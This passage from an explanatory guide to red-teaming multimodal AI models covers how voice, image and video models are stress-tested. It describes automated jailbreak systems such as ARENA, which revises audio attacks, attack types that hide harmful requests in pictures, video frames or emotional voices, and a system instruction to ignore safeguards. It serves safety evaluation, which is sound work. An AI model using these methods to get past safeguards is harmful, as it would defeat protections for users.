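Pendse and colleagues borrow further ideas from actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. Testers could use a separate computer profile for red teaming and debrief with colleagues afterwards. Managers could vary the assignments and employ current or former red teamers to notice when someone is struggling. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the weaknesses that testers find but may not cover how they feel about the work, so testers at different companies might be able to support each other. These are proposals, and what works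 in other professions may not work for red teamers. A more basic problem for contractors is that their jobs may not come with health benefits.

### Which version of the model to test

Depending on what the developers want to learn, testers can work on an early checkpoint without safety training, the trained model without its outer safeguards, or the finished product.

The early checkpoint shows how the model behaves before safety training, so the developer can see which problems that training has to solve and which were never there. But it follows instructions less well than the finished model, so if it fails to produce a dangerous answer, that may be because it lacks the ability. Developers may also need to do extra engineering to make it available, because they wouldn't normally run that version.

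Testers use the trained model, without outer filters, to check whether the safety training works. No filter can hide or cause a violation, so when a tester gets one, the developer knows that the model itself needs attention. The violation rate will be higher than users would see, because output checks would have stopped some of those answers.

Testing the finished product shows whether a violation reaches the user. It is the most realistic option, but it reveals the least about causes. In one GPT-4o failure, for example, the model began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to use approved voices and added a separate check that cuts off any other voice. If a tester hears no imitation in the finished product, either the training or the check may be responsible. If the conversation suddenly ends, the check may have caught an imitation or made a mistake. The developer needs to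 test with the check switched off to find out.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that even a complete product may lack account enforcement and the systems that detect and respond to abuse before release. Without these defences, a tester can keep going for a week, whereas a real attacker might lose an account after a few dozen attempts. Anthropic uses its standard released models for some outside testing of national security risks and non-commercial versions with different safeguards for other tests, depending on the threat.

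The interface also affects what testers can find. An API lets them send thousands of prompts automatically. A custom testing page can show several answers to one prompt side by side, which makes occasional failures easier to spot. Only the real app shows what happens when a user interrupts, hesitates or points a phone camera at something.

### GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-Live in 2026

OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024. The model's abilities opened up gradually.

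| Phase | Testers | Version | Inputs | Outputs | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single turn |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple turns |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with better safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple turns |
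| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple turns in real time |

In the first three phases, the testers used an internal tool. In the fourth, they talked to the model through the iPhone app's voice mode, then reviewed and labelled the results in the internal tool. The numbers of testers in the four phases add up to 170, but OpenAI described the whole group as more than 100 people, so some testers probably took part in more than one phase.

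Starting small made sense while the model was changing quickly, because ten people can adapt to a new checkpoint more easily than 65. But the order also determined when testers could first find each kind of failure. They could not find problems that build up over several turns until after the first phase, or violations in generated images until the third. They first used video when OpenAI was already comparing final candidates, which left the least time to fix anything they found. OpenAI was still testing the version for outside software developers when it published its results on 8 August.

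The number of testers, the inputs, the length of conversations and the safeguards all changed between phases, so a fall in violations wouldn't have shown that the safeguards were working. Testers might have found fewer violations because they were still learning how to use images, or more because there were twice as many of them.

The GPT-Live testing, which OpenAI described in July 2026, had a simpler design, with a baseline round before any safety training and then two more rounds, all without the outer safeguards. Internal and external testers worked in several languages, on subjects including scams, speaker identification and audio distortions. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes.

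Keeping those safeguards off made the rounds easier to compare, because an improvement was more likely to come from the model's training. But these red teamers couldn't find ways around the outer checks, or notice a check that interrupted people for no good reason. The last phase of GPT-4o testing, in the phone app, was closer to what users would get. A developer could run several rounds on the bare model and a final one on the whole product.

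OpenAI gave the number of testers for GPT-4o but not for GPT-Live. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a round with few findings had five testers or five hundred.

### How automated testing works: ARENA

An automated tester can run a full round of attacks on every new checkpoint. He, Huang and colleagues introduced one such tester, *ARENA*, in August 2026 for large audio-language models, which take in sound as well as text. It looks for a typed question that is harmless by itself and an audio clip that together lead the model to give harmful help. A check on transcripts might catch some of the spoken cases, but a recording of an explosion or a car crash contains no speech to transcribe.

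The attacks come from a controller, a language model that plans each attempt. The search works as follows:

1. The controller receives a harmful objective. It writes a typed question, decides whether the audio should be speech or another sound, and writes the words to speak or a description of the sound.
2. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, reads the typed question alone. If it finds the question unsafe, ARENA rejects the attempt before making any audio.
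3. Text-to-speech software reads out the words, or a sound generator makes a four-second clip.
4. The target model first has to say what it hears. It then receives the typed question with the same audio.
5. Another classifier, MD-Judge, examines the answer. It reports whether the target misheard the audio, refused, merely described the sound or came close to a violation.
6. The controller revises the attempt in light of that report. The loop ends when MD-Judge's score passes a threshold or after 30 revisions.
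7. ARENA keeps the attempt with the highest score, and Llama Guard 3 judges it once.

The controller never receives the final verdict during the search, so it can't keep adjusting an attempt until the final evaluator accepts it. An attempt succeeds only if the typed question passes the text check, the target recognises the intended audio, and its answer is unsafe, usable and based on what it heard. The last two conditions matter because a bad answer from a model that didn't understand the audio doesn't reveal a weakness in how it handles sound.

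He and colleagues built the controller from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They prepared 2,000 training cases, 1,200 with speech and 800 with other sounds, ran each one once and had MD-Judge score the results. They first trained the controller to imitate the attempts with positive scores, giving better ones more weight, up to three times as much for a full success as for a barely useful attempt. They then trained it on pairs of attempts to prefer the one with the higher score.

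The test used 520 harmful objectives from AdvBench, an existing collection not used in the training. The four target models were three open models, which the researchers ran themselves, and GPT-Audio, which they accessed through an API. For comparison, they used AJailBench and JALMBench, two collections of audio attacks that don't adapt to the target. The table shows the share of objectives on which each method succeeded.

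| Target model | ARENA | AJailBench | JALMBench | Average attempts by ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 87.9% | 31.2% | 12.6% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 71.5% | 10.8% | 11.9% | 9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | 68.1% | 25.3% | 10.7% | 12.5 |
| GPT-Audio | 75.4% | 24.6% | 11.3% | 11.4 |

Each figure is the share of typed questions that passed the text check multiplied by the share of those that led to a violation. On Qwen2-Audio, 96.3 percent of ARENA's questions passed and 74.2 percent of those led to a violation, which gives 71.5 percent. JALMBench scored so low partly because only 25.3 percent of its questions passed, and the rest counted as failures whatever the target did. Among those that passed, between 42 and 50 percent led to a violation. The comparison is fair if the developer wants to know what can get past a text filter, but it doesn't show that JALMBench is a weak test of audio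 in general.

Most of ARENA's advantage comes from revising failed attempts. Without any revisions, it succeeded on only 23 to 30 percent of its text-safe attempts against the three open models, a range that overlaps with the AJailBench results. With up to 30 revisions, the figures rose to 88, 74 and 68 percent, and most of the gain came in the first ten. The headline numbers therefore measure how often an attacker succeeds when allowed many revisions.

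The choice of recording also strongly affected the results. When ARENA generated 16 versions of a sound from the same description instead of one, its success rate rose from 70 to 95 percent on Audio Flamingo 3 and from 49 to 85 percent on MiMo-Audio. If a model refuses when given one recording of breaking glass, the tester learns little about how it will respond to another.

When the researchers replayed successful attacks unchanged on a different model, between 37 and 68 percent worked again. A developer can start with attacks that worked on someone else's model, but a new search will probably find more.

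ARENA's near-perfect pass rate on the text check might not hold with a different text filter. The controller gets feedback when Llama Guard 3 rejects a question, and the final score uses the same classifier, so another filter might stop more of the questions. The attacks were also less varied than those in JALMBench, scoring 32 to 34 percent on a measure of diversity, compared with 59 percent. Human testers would still be useful for finding kinds of failure that the 2,000 training cases didn't cover.

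### An automated test with images

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance built a comparable system for models that accept images and text, described in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*. They sorted 30 known attack techniques into six groups, three for text and three for images, based on whether a technique changes the layout, disguises the meaning or distorts the characters or pixels. A language model chooses one technique from each group, making sure they don't interfere with each other. A second model then writes the text, and an image generator makes the picture. The system can try up to ten times for each request.

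On 350 harmful requests in seven categories, the new system succeeded 97.7 percent of the time against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025. Its success rates against three open models were 99.7, 99.1 and 83.1 percent, with the lowest against VLGuard, a model with extra safety training. The best competing method succeeded 64.6 percent of the time on GPT-5 and needed an average of 3.8 queries, twice as many as the new system. GPT-4.1 both determined when the search could stop and scored the result, so there were up to ten chances for a grading mistake to count as a success.

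A smaller experiment suggests that the average of 95.5 percent owes more to the text techniques than to the images. On GPT-5, requests about illegal activities succeeded 8 percent of the time unaltered, 24 percent with only the image techniques, 94 percent with only the text techniques, and 100 percent with both. The experiment may understate what pictures can do, because the image-only version left the harmful request in plain words, where a filter could easily catch it. In tests with sound, He and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring the typed question to be harmless. A tester who wants to know whether a new kind of input has created a weakness needs a similar rule, or at least a text-only version of the same attack for comparison.

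## Testing models that read images and video

A model that has learned to refuse a harmful typed request must also recognise that request when part of it is a picture. *MMAligner* (2026) identified the range of internal signals at which a model refuses. Most harmful typed requests produced signals inside that range, but far fewer harmful requests with pictures did. The models failed to recognise many of the requests with pictures as harmful, but they could still refuse, since they did refuse inputs that produced signals inside the range.

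Adding a picture doesn't always weaken a refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* combined 472 harmful requests with different pictures and typed questions. When the typed words were harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90 percent of the time, with or without a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often when the picture was harmful too (77 percent, compared with 91 percent for text alone), while Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any picture, even a blank one. Since most of the models reacted mainly to the typed words, testers have good reason to concentrate on inputs whose typed words look innocent.

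### Four kinds of image test

A tester can start by checking whether the text and the image are each harmful on their own. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers four combinations of text and image that can lead to an unsafe answer, and *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) uses the same four.

| Typed words | Picture | Likely reason for a violation |
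|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | The refusal learned on text failed, perhaps because the picture weakened it |
| Harmful | Harmful | Unclear until the tester changes one part at a time |
| Harmless | Harmful | The model didn't treat the picture's content as a reason to refuse |
| Harmless | Harmless | The model missed what the two mean together |

The simplest test is to put a disallowed request in an image as text, which a model may check less closely than typed words, according to *UniSAFE* (2026). Testers should start with large, plain lettering, then try handwriting and posters. They should also present some harmless requests the same way to test for over-refusal.

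In the second kind of test, the harmful meaning arises only when the text and image are combined. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 such prompts, including one that asks whether to drink something and shows a photograph of bleach. Separate filters could pass both the text and the image. *UniSAFE* also splits a harmful instruction between the words and the picture, so the model has to combine them to recognise what the user wants.

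A picture can also supply misleading context. For example, a photograph of a laboratory might make a dangerous request look professional. Harmful pictures led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer some requests it otherwise refused. In about half of these cases, the model mentioned the picture before complying, which suggests that the picture had changed how it understood the request.

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a sensitive picture. In the ten-model comparison, refusal rates for harmless questions ranged from 1 to 6 percent across models, and rose to between 4 and 42 percent when an unrelated harmful picture was added. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) addresses both mistakes with training examples that keep the typed question fixed and change the picture so that the right response changes too. Testers can use the same design. For example, "How do I get this open?" is harmless with a photograph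 of a jam jar, but not with one of a neighbour's front door.

In the fourth kind of test, testers ask the model about a real person's identity, location or traits. One pair of prompts in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) requested a pop star's home address. The typed version named the singer, and the other showed a picture. A model may refuse the picture version because the address is private or because it can't identify the singer. To find out which, testers can ask for the name and the address in separate prompts and vary the clues, from a face alone to a name badge or street sign. They should use photographs of volunteers where possible, because a correct answer about a stranger would expose that person. A request to describe someone's clothes is a useful comparison, because the model should answer it.

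A model can commit a violation by answering questions about a person's traits, even when it doesn't know who the person is. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro accepted a user's suggestion that a person's appearance revealed their caste. In a text-only test, GPT-5.2 gave detailed technical advice on inferring people's politics from their faces, which Ma and colleagues classify as a prohibited practice under the EU AI Act.

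### What video adds

In a video, earlier events can change the meaning of a request. If a clip shows someone unlocking a bicycle, asking how to do it faster seems innocent. If an earlier shot shows a different person locking the bicycle, the same question would be a request for help with theft. Ma and colleagues included a test in which the danger is clear only when several pictures are considered together. The share of safe answers ranged from 65 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 90 percent for GPT-5.2. The test used still pictures, so it measured whether a model could connect scenes but not whether it could follow movement or timing.

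Models usually receive only a sample of a video's frames, because processing every frame would take a lot of computation. At 30 frames per second, a ten-minute video contains 18,000 frames, while sampling one per second leaves 600. If disallowed text appears for a fifth of a second and the model samples one frame per second, the model has only a one in five chance of receiving the text. A tester who runs the clip once and gets a harmless answer has probably learned nothing about how the model responds to the text. Placing the text at ten random points, one per run, raises the chance that the model receives it at least once to about 89 percent. A safety check outside the model may also sample different frames, and so miss something that the model receives.

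In a video, spoken words can make an ordinary scene threatening, and the picture can change what "do it now" refers to. Testers therefore need versions with only the pictures, only the sound, and both. For 100 requests, testing three versions at ten positions would take 3,000 runs. Testers can reduce the work by trying still frames first and making videos only where sequence, timing or sound could change the model's answer.

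### Typed prompts compared with picture prompts

For the 2025 study, 26 experienced red teamers wrote 363 pairs of prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each pair used the same strategy once in text alone and once with a picture. Ford and colleagues gave all 726 prompts to four models in May and June 2025. Seventeen people rated the 2,904 answers on a five-point scale of harm, without knowing which model had produced them or whether the prompt included a picture. The table gives the share of ratings above "not at all harmful".

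| Model | Text alone | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |
| All four | 35% | 31% |

Text alone was slightly more effective overall, and pictures were more effective only against Qwen VL Plus. The gap for GPT-4o remains large even without the "mildly harmful" ratings, with figures of 24 percent for text and 6 percent for pictures.

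In 211 of the study's 363 picture prompts, the harmful request was in the typed text and the picture was harmless. Another 89 put text inside the picture, and 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless words. The study therefore mainly measured the effect of adding a harmless picture to a harmful request, where the typed words could still trigger the model's text-based refusals.

Two later papers used the same prompts on these models' successors. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, published in February, had twelve English-speaking raters. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, published in May, kept nine of a pool of twelve to match a panel of nine Spanish speakers. These are the results in English:

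| Model | Text, 12 raters | Picture, 12 raters | Text, 9 raters | Picture, 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% | 30.5% | 31.9% |

Both papers report little difference between formats except for Pixtral Large, which was again more vulnerable to text. They differ on whether newer models are safer. The February paper reports that GPT and Claude became more vulnerable, but in the May paper's English results both are about as vulnerable as their predecessors. The numbers of ratings suggest that the two papers used the same English answers. If so, the three raters excluded from the May paper must have judged about half of GPT-5's answers harmful, and the decline in safety reported in February may reflect their judgement more than a change in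 the models. The May paper's headline improvement for GPT, from 19 to 15 percent, is also uncertain because only the newer figure includes Spanish prompts.

### Requests rendered as pictures in seven languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested picture prompts with no accompanying typed message, which made up only a quarter of the picture prompts in Ford and colleagues' study. They drew three samples of 140 harmful prompts from an existing collection and machine-translated them into six other languages. They gave three models each prompt both as typed text and as a picture of black text on a white background. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the violation rates for four of the languages.

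| Language | GPT-4.1 mini, typed / picture | Llama 4 Scout, typed / picture | Qwen2-VL, typed / picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% / 5% | 11% / 4% | 2% / 3% |
| Spanish | 1% / 10% | 2% / 4% | 1% / 2% |
| Slovenian | 2% / 21% | 5% / 22% | 9% / 29% |
| Valencian | 1% / 32% | 3% / 6% | 5% / 16% |

Pictures usually raised the violation rate, and the biggest increases were in languages with less training data. Llama 4 Scout was an exception in English, where pictures lowered its violation rate. It also refused more of the English pictures than the typed prompts (84 percent compared with 74), so the lower rate wasn't just a result of failing to read them. Derner and Batistič also tested a system instruction to ignore safeguards. With GPT-4.1 mini, combining that instruction with a picture often produced fewer violations than the picture alone, perhaps because the instruction triggered the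 model's safeguards.

An English-only test would have missed most of this weakness. But the researchers checked only some of the machine translations, so errors may remain. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results may not hold for languages such as Arabic or Hindi.

In the May 2026 study, human translators put the prompts into Mexican Spanish. Role-play attacks became less effective than in English, while prompts that paired a harmful picture with harmless words became more effective. The most vulnerable model also changed, from Pixtral Large in English to Qwen Omni in Spanish. Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training that recognises English rhetoric better than its Spanish equivalent. That explanation seems doubtful, because poorer recognition should make the Spanish role-play attacks more effective. Translation may have made them less persuasive, and different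 people rated the answers in each language.

### GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models

Ma and colleagues tested five models with ordinary safety benchmarks and with attacks, both in text and with pictures. The table gives the average share of safe answers, so higher numbers are better.

| Model | Text benchmarks | Text attacks | Picture benchmarks | Picture attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
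| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 68.0% | 68.3% |

These results don't show that pictures made GPT-5.2 safer under attack, because the text and picture tests used different kinds of attacks. The text tests applied 30 attack methods to each of 100 harmful requests, including methods that revise the attack over several turns. At least one method succeeded on 94 of the 100 requests to GPT-5.2. The picture attacks came from three existing collections and didn't adapt to the model, because Ma and colleagues considered generating new adversarial images too slow and unstable.

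They nevertheless expect GPT-5.2 to withstand adaptive image attacks. Its text results and the success of Zhao and colleagues' automated search against the earlier GPT-5 are both reasons to doubt this.

The averages also hide large differences between types of image test. When harmless text and a harmless image became dangerous in combination, all five models gave safe answers at least 87 percent of the time. For memes whose harm depended on cultural knowledge, the models gave safe answers between 55 and 89 percent of the time. A developer that ran only the first type of test would get a much more reassuring result.

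In the multilingual part, the models judged whether prompts and answers in up to 18 languages were safe, so the scores don't measure the models' own refusals. On a standard set of prompts, all five models scored between 0.81 and 0.85 out of 1. On prompts based on the rules of particular countries and regions, the scores ranged from 0.33 for Doubao 1.8 to 0.84 for GPT-5.2. The attack tests gave more direct evidence that safety differs between languages. Under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97 percent of the time in English and 3 percent in Chinese.

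### Why the results conflict

The choice of prompts explains much of the disagreement. Ford and colleagues found in May 2026 that the prompt accounted for more of the variation in results than the model did. A study that mostly adds harmless pictures to harmful requests can find text more effective, while one that moves the whole request into a picture finds the opposite. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), another multilingual test, found that attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time when the harmful intent was in the words and 32 percent when it was mainly in the picture. The rate for pictures may be lower because some models resisted them and others did not understand them.

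Röttger and colleagues call an answer "safe by accident" if it is harmless but shows no recognition of the danger, for instance because the model misread the picture or asked an unnecessary question. They tested ten models in August 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they still illustrate the problem. MiniCPM-2.6 and Qwen-2-VL each gave unsafe answers to 7.3 percent of the prompts, but 9 percent of MiniCPM-2.6's answers were safe by accident, compared with 53 percent of Qwen-2-VL's. Without those answers, the unsafe share is 8 percent for MiniCPM-2.6 and about 16 percent for Qwen-2-VL. A future version of Qwen-2-VL that understood pictures better could therefore give more unsafe answers, unless its refusals also improved.

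Replacing a picture with a text description helps testers distinguish poor understanding from weak refusals. When Röttger and colleagues did this, MiniCPM-2.6's unsafe answers fell from 7.3 to 2.5 percent, and its accidentally safe answers, which are safe only because the model misunderstood the prompt, fell from 9 to 2.3 percent. GPT-4o's unsafe answers stayed at 1 percent, while its accidentally safe ones fell from 5.5 to 0.5 percent. Testers can also ask the model to describe the picture in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't influence the answer being tested. If the description is wrong, a harmless answer to the original prompt is weak evidence that the safeguard works.

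## Testing how a voice model responds to speech

A developer with a large collection of typed safety prompts can turn it into a speech test cheaply. The usual method has five steps:

1. Take a prompt from an existing text test.
2. Have text-to-speech software (TTS) read it aloud.
3. Play the recording to the voice model, which answers in speech.
4. Transcribe the answer.
5. Give the transcript to the grader that already marks the text test.

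In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o by converting text prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its own TTS system. The company could therefore reuse its existing datasets and grading tools, and directly compare typed and spoken versions of the same requests.

### The GPT-4o result

OpenAI scored 95 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the typed prompts as "not unsafe", and 93 percent of its answers to the spoken ones. It concluded that refusals learned in text had transferred strongly to audio, which is accurate and is the more useful description for deciding whether speech needs its own safety training from scratch. But failures rose from 5 to 7 percent, and this relative increase of 40 percent is more useful for judging how much protection a user loses by speaking instead of typing.

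The 40 percent increase is approximate because OpenAI rounded the scores to two decimal places. The unrounded increase could be anywhere from about 18 to 67 percent. The gap of two percentage points could also easily be due to chance if the test used 500 prompts, but almost certainly not if it used 5,000.

Totals can also hide changes in individual answers. If 5 percent of typed prompts and 7 percent of spoken ones fail, the two versions might share nearly all their failures or none of them. If they share none, switching from text to speech changed the verdict on 12 percent of the prompts. Testers should therefore compare results prompt by prompt. Over-refusal hardly changed in GPT-4o, which avoided it in 81 percent of typed cases and 82 percent of spoken ones.

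Other models may behave differently. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts in text and audio, and found that Phi-4's answers tended to be more toxic when the prompt was audio, and Qwen2's when it was text. These differences were fairly small. Refusal rates varied much more by topic, and were higher for drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations than for some other topics.

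Researchers still test voice models with text benchmarks read aloud. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, published in September 2026, used 588 harmful spoken requests. All of them came from text benchmarks, including 498 from AdvBench, and one fixed TTS voice read them word for word. As the paper acknowledges, a model that internally converts such a clip into something like a transcript may just be applying what it learned from text. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle speech in general.

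### What TTS leaves out

OpenAI left out or reworked prompts that can't be read aloud sensibly, such as equations, code and text that depends on spacing or symbols for its layout. It reasoned that people wouldn't speak these to a voice assistant. A bad result may also come from the text-to-speech software instead of the model. Testers can catch many of these cases by transcribing each clip and discarding clips whose transcripts don't match the prompt.

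Test prompts generated with text-to-speech software are cleaner than real speech. The software produces finished sentences at a steady pace with no background noise, whereas people hesitate, correct themselves and talk over the television. OpenAI warned that its tests might not capture intonation, emotional tone, background noise or cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time). Grading only a transcript of the model's reply also ignores how the reply sounds.

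#### Accents and languages

OpenAI tested GPT-4o with different accents. It used Voice Engine to generate prompts in 27 English voices, based on samples from speakers of different genders from a wide range of countries, and in three of its official system voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices than with the system voices. On a set of internal conversations, OpenAI found that the voice made no difference to when the model refused or complied.

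That is good evidence that the sound of an accent didn't matter much in English. It is weaker evidence about the people who have those accents, because every voice read the same fluent text, while real speakers also differ in vocabulary, grammar and rhythm. Testers also need to look at each voice separately, because if one voice out of 27 had twice the failure rate of the others, the overall rate would rise by less than 4 percent of its value, which would be easy to miss.

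Language seems to matter more than accent. *RedVox* (2026), an independent test published in June, compared speech models from several developers and found higher odds of an unsafe or controversial answer in every language tested except English, although the result for German wasn't statistically significant. The odds roughly doubled in Spanish. If 5 percent of answers in English were unsafe or controversial, doubled odds would mean about 9.5 percent in Spanish.

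Audio raised the odds as well, and its effect compounded that of using a language other than English. *RedVox* compared text alone with four conditions that included audio: speech, silence and two kinds of noise. In every non-English language, German included, at least one of these conditions widened the gap with English. A developer that tests speech only in English and other languages only in text would miss the wider gap.

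The effect of audio was generally stronger in the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, than in GPT-Realtime-2, the reference model. Google's closed Gemini models showed no significant extra effect.

#### Emotion and other cues in the voice

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) played harmful spoken requests to several models, keeping the words and the speaker the same while varying the emotion and its intensity. Some emotions produced far more unsafe answers than others, and moderate intensity was often the most dangerous. A tester who compared only a neutral voice with a furious one could therefore miss the worst case.

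In those tests the words were harmful and the voice weakened the refusal. *VoxSafeBench* also tests harmless words that are unsafe to answer normally because of the speaker, the delivery or the surroundings. For example, a question about driving home needs a different answer if the speaker is slurring. Most models failed these tests badly. Strong text models responded nearly perfectly when the testers wrote the cue out in words, so not knowing the right response doesn't explain the failures.

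The models responded best to signs of impairment such as slurred speech, less well to a child's voice and worst to emotion. They still did worst on emotion when human recordings replaced the synthetic ones, so artificial-sounding voices don't fully explain the result. Most models also handled an unsafe background better than a child audible in the background. The best score for noticing the child was only 49.3 percent.

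The two findings on emotion are compatible. An angry voice can make a model less reliable at refusing harmful requests, and the same model can still fail to answer more carefully when the speaker sounds angry. Testers need to try both harmful words in different voices and harmless words in a voice that should change the answer.

#### Noise, echo and over-refusal

OpenAI reported anecdotally in 2024 that GPT-4o had seemed less reliably safe during testing when the input was of low quality, had background noise or contained echoes. Interrupting the model while it was speaking, intentionally or not, had a similar effect. OpenAI gave no rates, and described the safeguards for these weaknesses as undeveloped or still in progress. *RedVox* tests the effect of noise more systematically.

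A tester who adds noise should also check that the model still understands the request, because an answer to a misheard request may be safe only by accident. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* accounts for comprehension in both its violation rates and its refusal rates.

Background sound can also make a request more acceptable. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests over-refusal by combining speech that sounds harmful with a background that makes it innocent. In one example, the background shows that the speaker is responding to an emergency. Earlier audio tests of over-refusal used datasets converted directly from text, so they couldn't include cases like this. Testers can also play the same speech without the background, and a model that refuses both versions has probably ignored the sound.

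### Two evaluations for GPT-Live

In July 2026, OpenAI published GPT-Live's results on two voice-native test sets, one made of users' recordings and the other of synthetic prompts based on OpenAI's policies. The synthetic set still relies on text-to-speech, but its prompts were written with voice risks in mind rather than taken from a text test.

The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the system it replaced. A score of 1 would mean that every response was acceptable.

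| Category | AVM, recordings | GPT-Live-1, recordings | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The clearest improvement is in illicit behaviour, where failures on the recordings fell from 26 to 3 percent. Results for self-harm improved in both tests. Results for mental health improved a lot on the synthetic prompts but not at all on the recordings, and those for emotional reliance improved in one test and worsened in the other.

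Emotional reliance is unhealthy dependence on the model for emotional support. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, it noticed signs of attachment, such as a user telling the model, "This is our last day together." It added text benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as part of a project that involved more than 170 mental health experts.

#### Why emotional reliance went both ways

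The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. In a simple comparison, a drop of that size becomes significant at about 270 prompts, which suggests that the set was smaller. Still, failures rose from 12 to 18 percent, and a small test can't rule out a real decline.

Another possible explanation is that the two sets differ in content. OpenAI describes the synthetic risks as clear and deliberately constructed, unlike the longer, more ambiguous conversations in the recordings. In a synthetic prompt, someone might say they have dropped all their friends because the assistant is enough for them. In a real conversation, the same dependence might build up over an hour without any one sentence that calls for a different response. Safety training could easily fix the first kind of case without affecting the second.

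AVM also did much worse on the synthetic prompts, failing 28 percent of them, so its successor had more room to improve.

The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, followed a similar pattern. Its score for emotional reliance stayed at 0.78 on the recordings and rose from 0.72 to 0.89 on the synthetic prompts. The two models aren't independent evidence because the same company trained them, but the repeated pattern makes it less likely that the difference between the tests is due to chance. The results suggest that OpenAI's training was effective for obvious cases of emotional reliance, but they provide no evidence of progress on subtle ones. They also don't establish that GPT-Live-1 is worse than AVM.

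Both of OpenAI's test sets concentrate on the older models' failures, which favours the new model. This makes it more notable that GPT-Live-1 didn't improve on emotional reliance in real conversations. OpenAI adds that failures on the recordings can be subtler and less severe than those on the synthetic prompts.

Neither test shows whether GPT-Live became more cautious overall. A model that ended every conversation about illegal drugs would score well on illicit behaviour, but it couldn't help a worried parent who asked about them. The 2024 results for GPT-4o included a score for over-refusal, but the GPT-Live card doesn't.

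OpenAI has a more direct way to test text models for subtle failures. Its offline tests for GPT-5.1 typically used very long conversations in which some of the earlier replies were undesirable ones from OpenAI's past models, so the new model had to recover from a conversation that had already gone wrong. A voice version would need the earlier turns as audio, because a transcript leaves out the user's and the model's tone of voice.

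### Consent and privacy in recordings

Real recordings contain most of what text-to-speech leaves out. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Even if only a small fraction share their audio, those recordings are far more varied than 27 voice samples.

Before using a recording in the test, OpenAI checks the user's permissions and whether the user has since opted out or deleted the data. It filters out ineligible recordings, then takes steps to remove personal information and de-identify the rest.

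Speech is harder to anonymise than text because the voice can identify someone, and so can background sounds such as a station announcement. A developer could disguise the voice, but this might remove the accent or emotion that made the recording useful. Cutting out names and addresses leaves gaps that the model may treat as pauses. The GPT-Live card doesn't specify how OpenAI dealt with these problems.

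The card also doesn't make fully clear whether the model received the original audio or only a transcript. It describes transcribing the audio, then generating the model's response, then evaluating that response. If the model received only the transcript, the test covers what people say to voice models but not tone, hesitation or noise. *Introducing GPT‑Live* calls the evaluations "audio-native", which suggests that the model received the original audio.

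Requiring consent probably leaves the most serious cases underrepresented in the sample, because someone who talks to an assistant about suicide or an illegal purchase may be less willing to share the conversation than someone who asks for recipes. Some recordings also capture people who haven't consented, such as a partner in the next room. A careful developer would exclude those clips, but then the test would contain too little cross-talk.

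Users can also withdraw their recordings later, which changes the set. To compare a new model with an old one fairly, the developer has to run both on the remaining recordings instead of relying on the old model's published score. Outsiders can't repeat the test unless the developer gives them access to private conversations. Paid volunteers could re-enact some of the transcripts for an outside evaluator. Their emotion would be acted, but they could keep the hesitations and interruptions.

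### Testing a conversation without fixed turns

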